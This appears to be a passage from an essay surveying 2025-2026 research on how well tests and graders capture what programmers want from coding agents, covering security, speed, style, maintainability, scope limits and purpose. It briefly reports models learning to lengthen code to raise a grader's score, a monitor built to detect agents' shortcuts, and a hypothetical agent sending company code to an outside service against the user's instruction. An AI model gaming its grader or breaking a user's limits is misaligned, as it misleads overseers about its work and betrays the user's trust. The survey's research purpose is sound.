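Tests can often check security, but few requests mention it. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features in open-source Python projects. A human programmer originally wrote each feature with a security flaw, which someone later fixed. The agent receives a request that describes only the feature. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks for the flaw.

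Using Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent SWE-agent wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. In one of them, a function for checking passwords gave the right answer every time but returned immediately when an account had no usable password, so an attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist.

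Later models write working code far more often, while security has improved less. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, running in another agent, OpenCode, produced working code for 93.0% of the SusVibes tasks and secure code for 28.5%. The paper proposes a tool that attacks the functions an agent has changed and sends any successful attack back to the agent so it can repair the code. The tool raised security scores in every setup the paper reports.

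A newer benchmark covers more languages and larger pieces of code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks, in which an agent writes a function, a file or a larger part of a project. Six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure for 25.1% of them.

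Agents did best on flaws they could avoid by writing each line carefully. Averaged over the six agents, the code worked and was secure in 34.3% of attempts when the risk was a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list, but in only 0.7% when the risk was revealing private information. To avoid revealing it, an agent has to know which information is private, and the specification didn't include that.

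In a second experiment, the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code. GPT-5.6-Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 points each, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1 point. The reminder hardly affected how often the code worked. It did little to improve how agents handled private information, where they need a decision from the user as well as more care.

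Zhao and colleagues had less success with hints. Telling the agent exactly which type of flaw to avoid raised the secure share only from 11.8% to 15.1%. However, their agent was older, and its ordinary instructions already included a general reminder about security.

Both benchmarks consist of features that people have got wrong before, so the figures don't show how often agents write insecure code in everyday work. They do show that tests of whether a feature works are a poor guide to whether it is safe. The usual defence of the hidden-test model is strong here, because both benchmarks measure security with hidden tests. The exception is a flaw that depends on an unstated policy, because nobody can write a test for it until someone decides what the policy is.

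Speed is another quality that agents could test but usually don't. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow software and found that only one in nine included a performance test. About a third of the performance tests and benchmarks used a very small workload. Of 30 merged fixes that the researchers measured, 18 delivered the improvement and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

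A timed test also needs a limit, and to set it the test's author has to know how much data to expect. The slow `dedupe` would satisfy a user with ten values but not one with a million, and the user may not have mentioned the amount in the request.

### Readability, structure and style

Programmers often care about how code is written as well as what it does, and a program can check some of these preferences without running the code. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Vibe Checker*, collects 30 instructions of this kind, each with an automatic checker that reports whether the code complies. One instruction limits the length of each line, and another limits the number of branches in a function.

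The researchers added five instructions to each of 2,195 programming problems and tested 31 models. When models received all five at once, Claude 4 Opus did best on everyday tasks, following every instruction on 46.75% of them. GPT-5 did best on contest problems, at 40.95%. With a single instruction, Claude 4 Opus complied on 88.8% of the everyday tasks. If it had followed each of five instructions that reliably and independently, it would have met all five about 55% of the time.

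Adding five instructions also reduced the share of programs that passed the ordinary tests by about 6% on average. Newer models may well do better on both measures.

Zhong and colleagues also compared their scores with more than 800,000 votes on LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. A mixture of test results and instruction-following matched the voters' ranking of models better than either alone. Instruction-following was the better single predictor on everyday tasks, by one measure, and test results were the better one on contest problems. The comparison ranks whole models, so it doesn't show why people preferred a particular answer. But it suggests that hidden tests reflect what programmers want better on contest problems than in everyday work.

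Other wishes about structure are harder to reduce to a rule. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. One task asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints every warning in a C++ program. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through `LOG_WARNING` and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, but the benchmark rejects the patch. If someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of those warnings will go there.

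The maintainer's objection is still about behaviour, but it concerns how a future version of the program will behave. A grader could test for this by changing `LOG_WARNING` and checking that the whole warning moves. Ma and colleagues used the same approach when they disabled parts of the library. It works when the maintainer knows which change to expect. Readable code is valuable partly because nobody knows what the next change will be, and no finite set of altered programs can cover every possible change.

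*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tests maintainability by adding a second task that builds on the first, then comparing work that starts from an agent's code with work that starts from a human's. It concludes that agents' code creates maintenance problems that compound as people reuse and extend it.

Evidence from code already in use is more favourable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reversed OpenAI Codex's changes about half as often as people's and Devin's about 1.3 times as often, with no clear difference for the other three agents. None of the five agents' changes caused measurably more follow-up work per changed line than people's did. But reviewers had already approved this code, so the result doesn't show how maintainable agents' code is before review.

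Matching a project's existing code isn't always good. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure, and more secure code when it was secure. An agent that imitates the surrounding code may give reviewers the consistency they want but also copy a flaw they would want to avoid.

### Limits on how the agent works

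A user who asks for one bug fix usually doesn't want the agent to reorganise the rest of the project. FrontierCode checks this by limiting which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add. It uses a language model to check limits that depend on the meaning of a change.

Sometimes a coding agent should leave the code unchanged. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) measures how often agents do so, including on issues that somebody has already resolved. The tests for such an issue pass before the agent starts, so a patch full of needless changes can score as well as no patch. The paper therefore checks separately whether the agent changed any code, ignoring changes to comments, documentation and tests.

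Violations of other limits leave no trace in the finished code. Suppose a user tells the agent not to send any of the company's code to an outside service. If the agent sends some anyway and then writes a correct `dedupe`, neither the tests nor a review of the patch will reveal the violation. The grader needs a record of the agent's commands, like the one the Qwen Team's monitor used to detect shortcuts.

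Such a check examines the agent's conduct rather than the program. A defender could still call it a hidden test, but adding it changes the model more than adding another input to the suite would.

### The purpose behind the request

Suppose someone asks for a `dedupe` function so that nobody on a mailing list receives the same email twice. One person's address appears once in capitals and once in lower case, and the function keeps both because it treats them as different. This satisfies the literal request, but the person still gets two emails.

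If the user had explained the purpose, the hidden-test model could represent it with a test that includes both spellings and expects one address. But the test's author first has to learn the purpose, and the request is often a poor source. Lu, Zeng and colleagues compared task descriptions written from different parts of the recorded work. Among tasks completed in one session, a description based on the first message fully covered only 49% of the requirements, while one based on the whole record covered 78%. For work that spanned several sessions, the figures were 26% and 75%.

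The programmer's purpose may also depend on things outside the program. The emails might go out twice because another part of the company uses a different list. The best response would then be to leave `dedupe` alone and explain the problem. A test suite for `dedupe` can't reward that response. A test of the whole mailing system could detect the second email, but the user only asked for a function.

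### Can wider checks close the gap?

Developers can combine tests with other checks. For FrontierCode, maintainers spent more than 40 hours per task writing criteria for their own projects. Some criteria are tests or limits on which files may change, and a language model judges others, such as readability. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential. Otherwise, its score depends on the number and weight of the criteria it meets.

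The criteria are tested on a deliberately bad solution, which should fail, and on a valid but unusual one, which should pass. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. *SWE Atlas* (2026) similarly requires the tests that agents write to pass on the working program and fail after the grader replaces the relevant code with an empty function.

Agents have improved on these wider measures. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks in June 2026. By October, the best score on the revised version was 54.6%, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because the revision gives zero to any run flagged for unfair use of the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

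Graders can disagree about whether code follows even a clearly stated rule. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, had six models build a small web service under a set of rules, such as one forbidding its parts to call each other directly. A program checked the code against the rules, and a language model scored how well the code complied. Their results correlated at only 0.21, and each caught violations that the other missed. Canedo sees this as a reason to use both. It also means that a developer who used only one would often approve code that the other would mark down.

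The Qwen Team tried broader graders on web pages, where ordinary tests check little of the appearance. In *The Verification Horizon*, a language model scored each page from its code and screenshots, using a checklist that averaged about 26 items. Functionality made up 38% of the items, and the rest covered content, layout, ease of use and similar qualities. The team compared the scores with human judgements on 671 tasks attempted by eight models.

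The checklist ranked the eight models much as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But when comparing two pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, though ties may explain some of the disagreement. A grader like this can be good enough for choosing between models but still give unreliable feedback on a particular page.

As a training reward, it had a further weakness. Models learned to write longer and longer code because this raised their scores. The team therefore built a grader that uses the page:

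1. A language model reads the task and information about the page, and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a browser and records what happens.
3. Another model scores the recording and the code against the checklist.

Training with this grader improved results on the team's test tasks, while the length of the code stayed stable. The team also used the grader to choose the best of four attempts as training examples, which raised a partly trained model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84. This gain is good evidence that the grader measures something people want. But the grader plans every action before seeing how the page responds, so it can miss a fault that appears only after an unexpected result. A model still gives the final score, and a stronger agent may find new ways to influence it.

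### When does a hidden test become any judgement at all?

A defender of the hidden-test model can call every check in the previous examples a hidden test, but the model then loses what made it attractive, which was a definite claim about what the hidden information looks like. The assistance game allows this broad definition because its hidden information can be anything that encodes the user's goal.

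The author of an ordinary test can write it before seeing the agent's program, and anyone who runs it should get the same result. Both are also true of a limit on line length, a rule about which files may change, and the check that disables a library's code, once the grader knows where that code is. So these checks extend the model without making it vague.

A checklist scored by a language model is a borderline case. Its author can write the criteria in advance, but the result depends on the judge. If two people disagree about whether a page is easy to use, the grader's score is a third opinion and may not settle the question. The hidden-test model still partly applies, because a criterion such as "the menu closes when the user clicks outside it" leaves much less room for interpretation than "the layout looks professional".

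The broadest hidden test is whether the user would approve of the result after examining everything about it. This covers readability, conduct and purpose, and can include wishes that the user forms on seeing the program. But it reduces to the claim that the user wants whatever the user would accept. No program could count as evidence against that claim, and the agent can't use it to decide whether to sort a list or keep its order. The agent still has to work out what the user would approve of, which is the problem the model was supposed to describe.

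Counting the judgements of graders and maintainers as hidden tests can cover more of what programmers want, but it weakens the practical advantages of tests, such as reliability and consistent results. The Qwen Team's first grader gave higher scores to longer code, and METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human patches their projects had merged.
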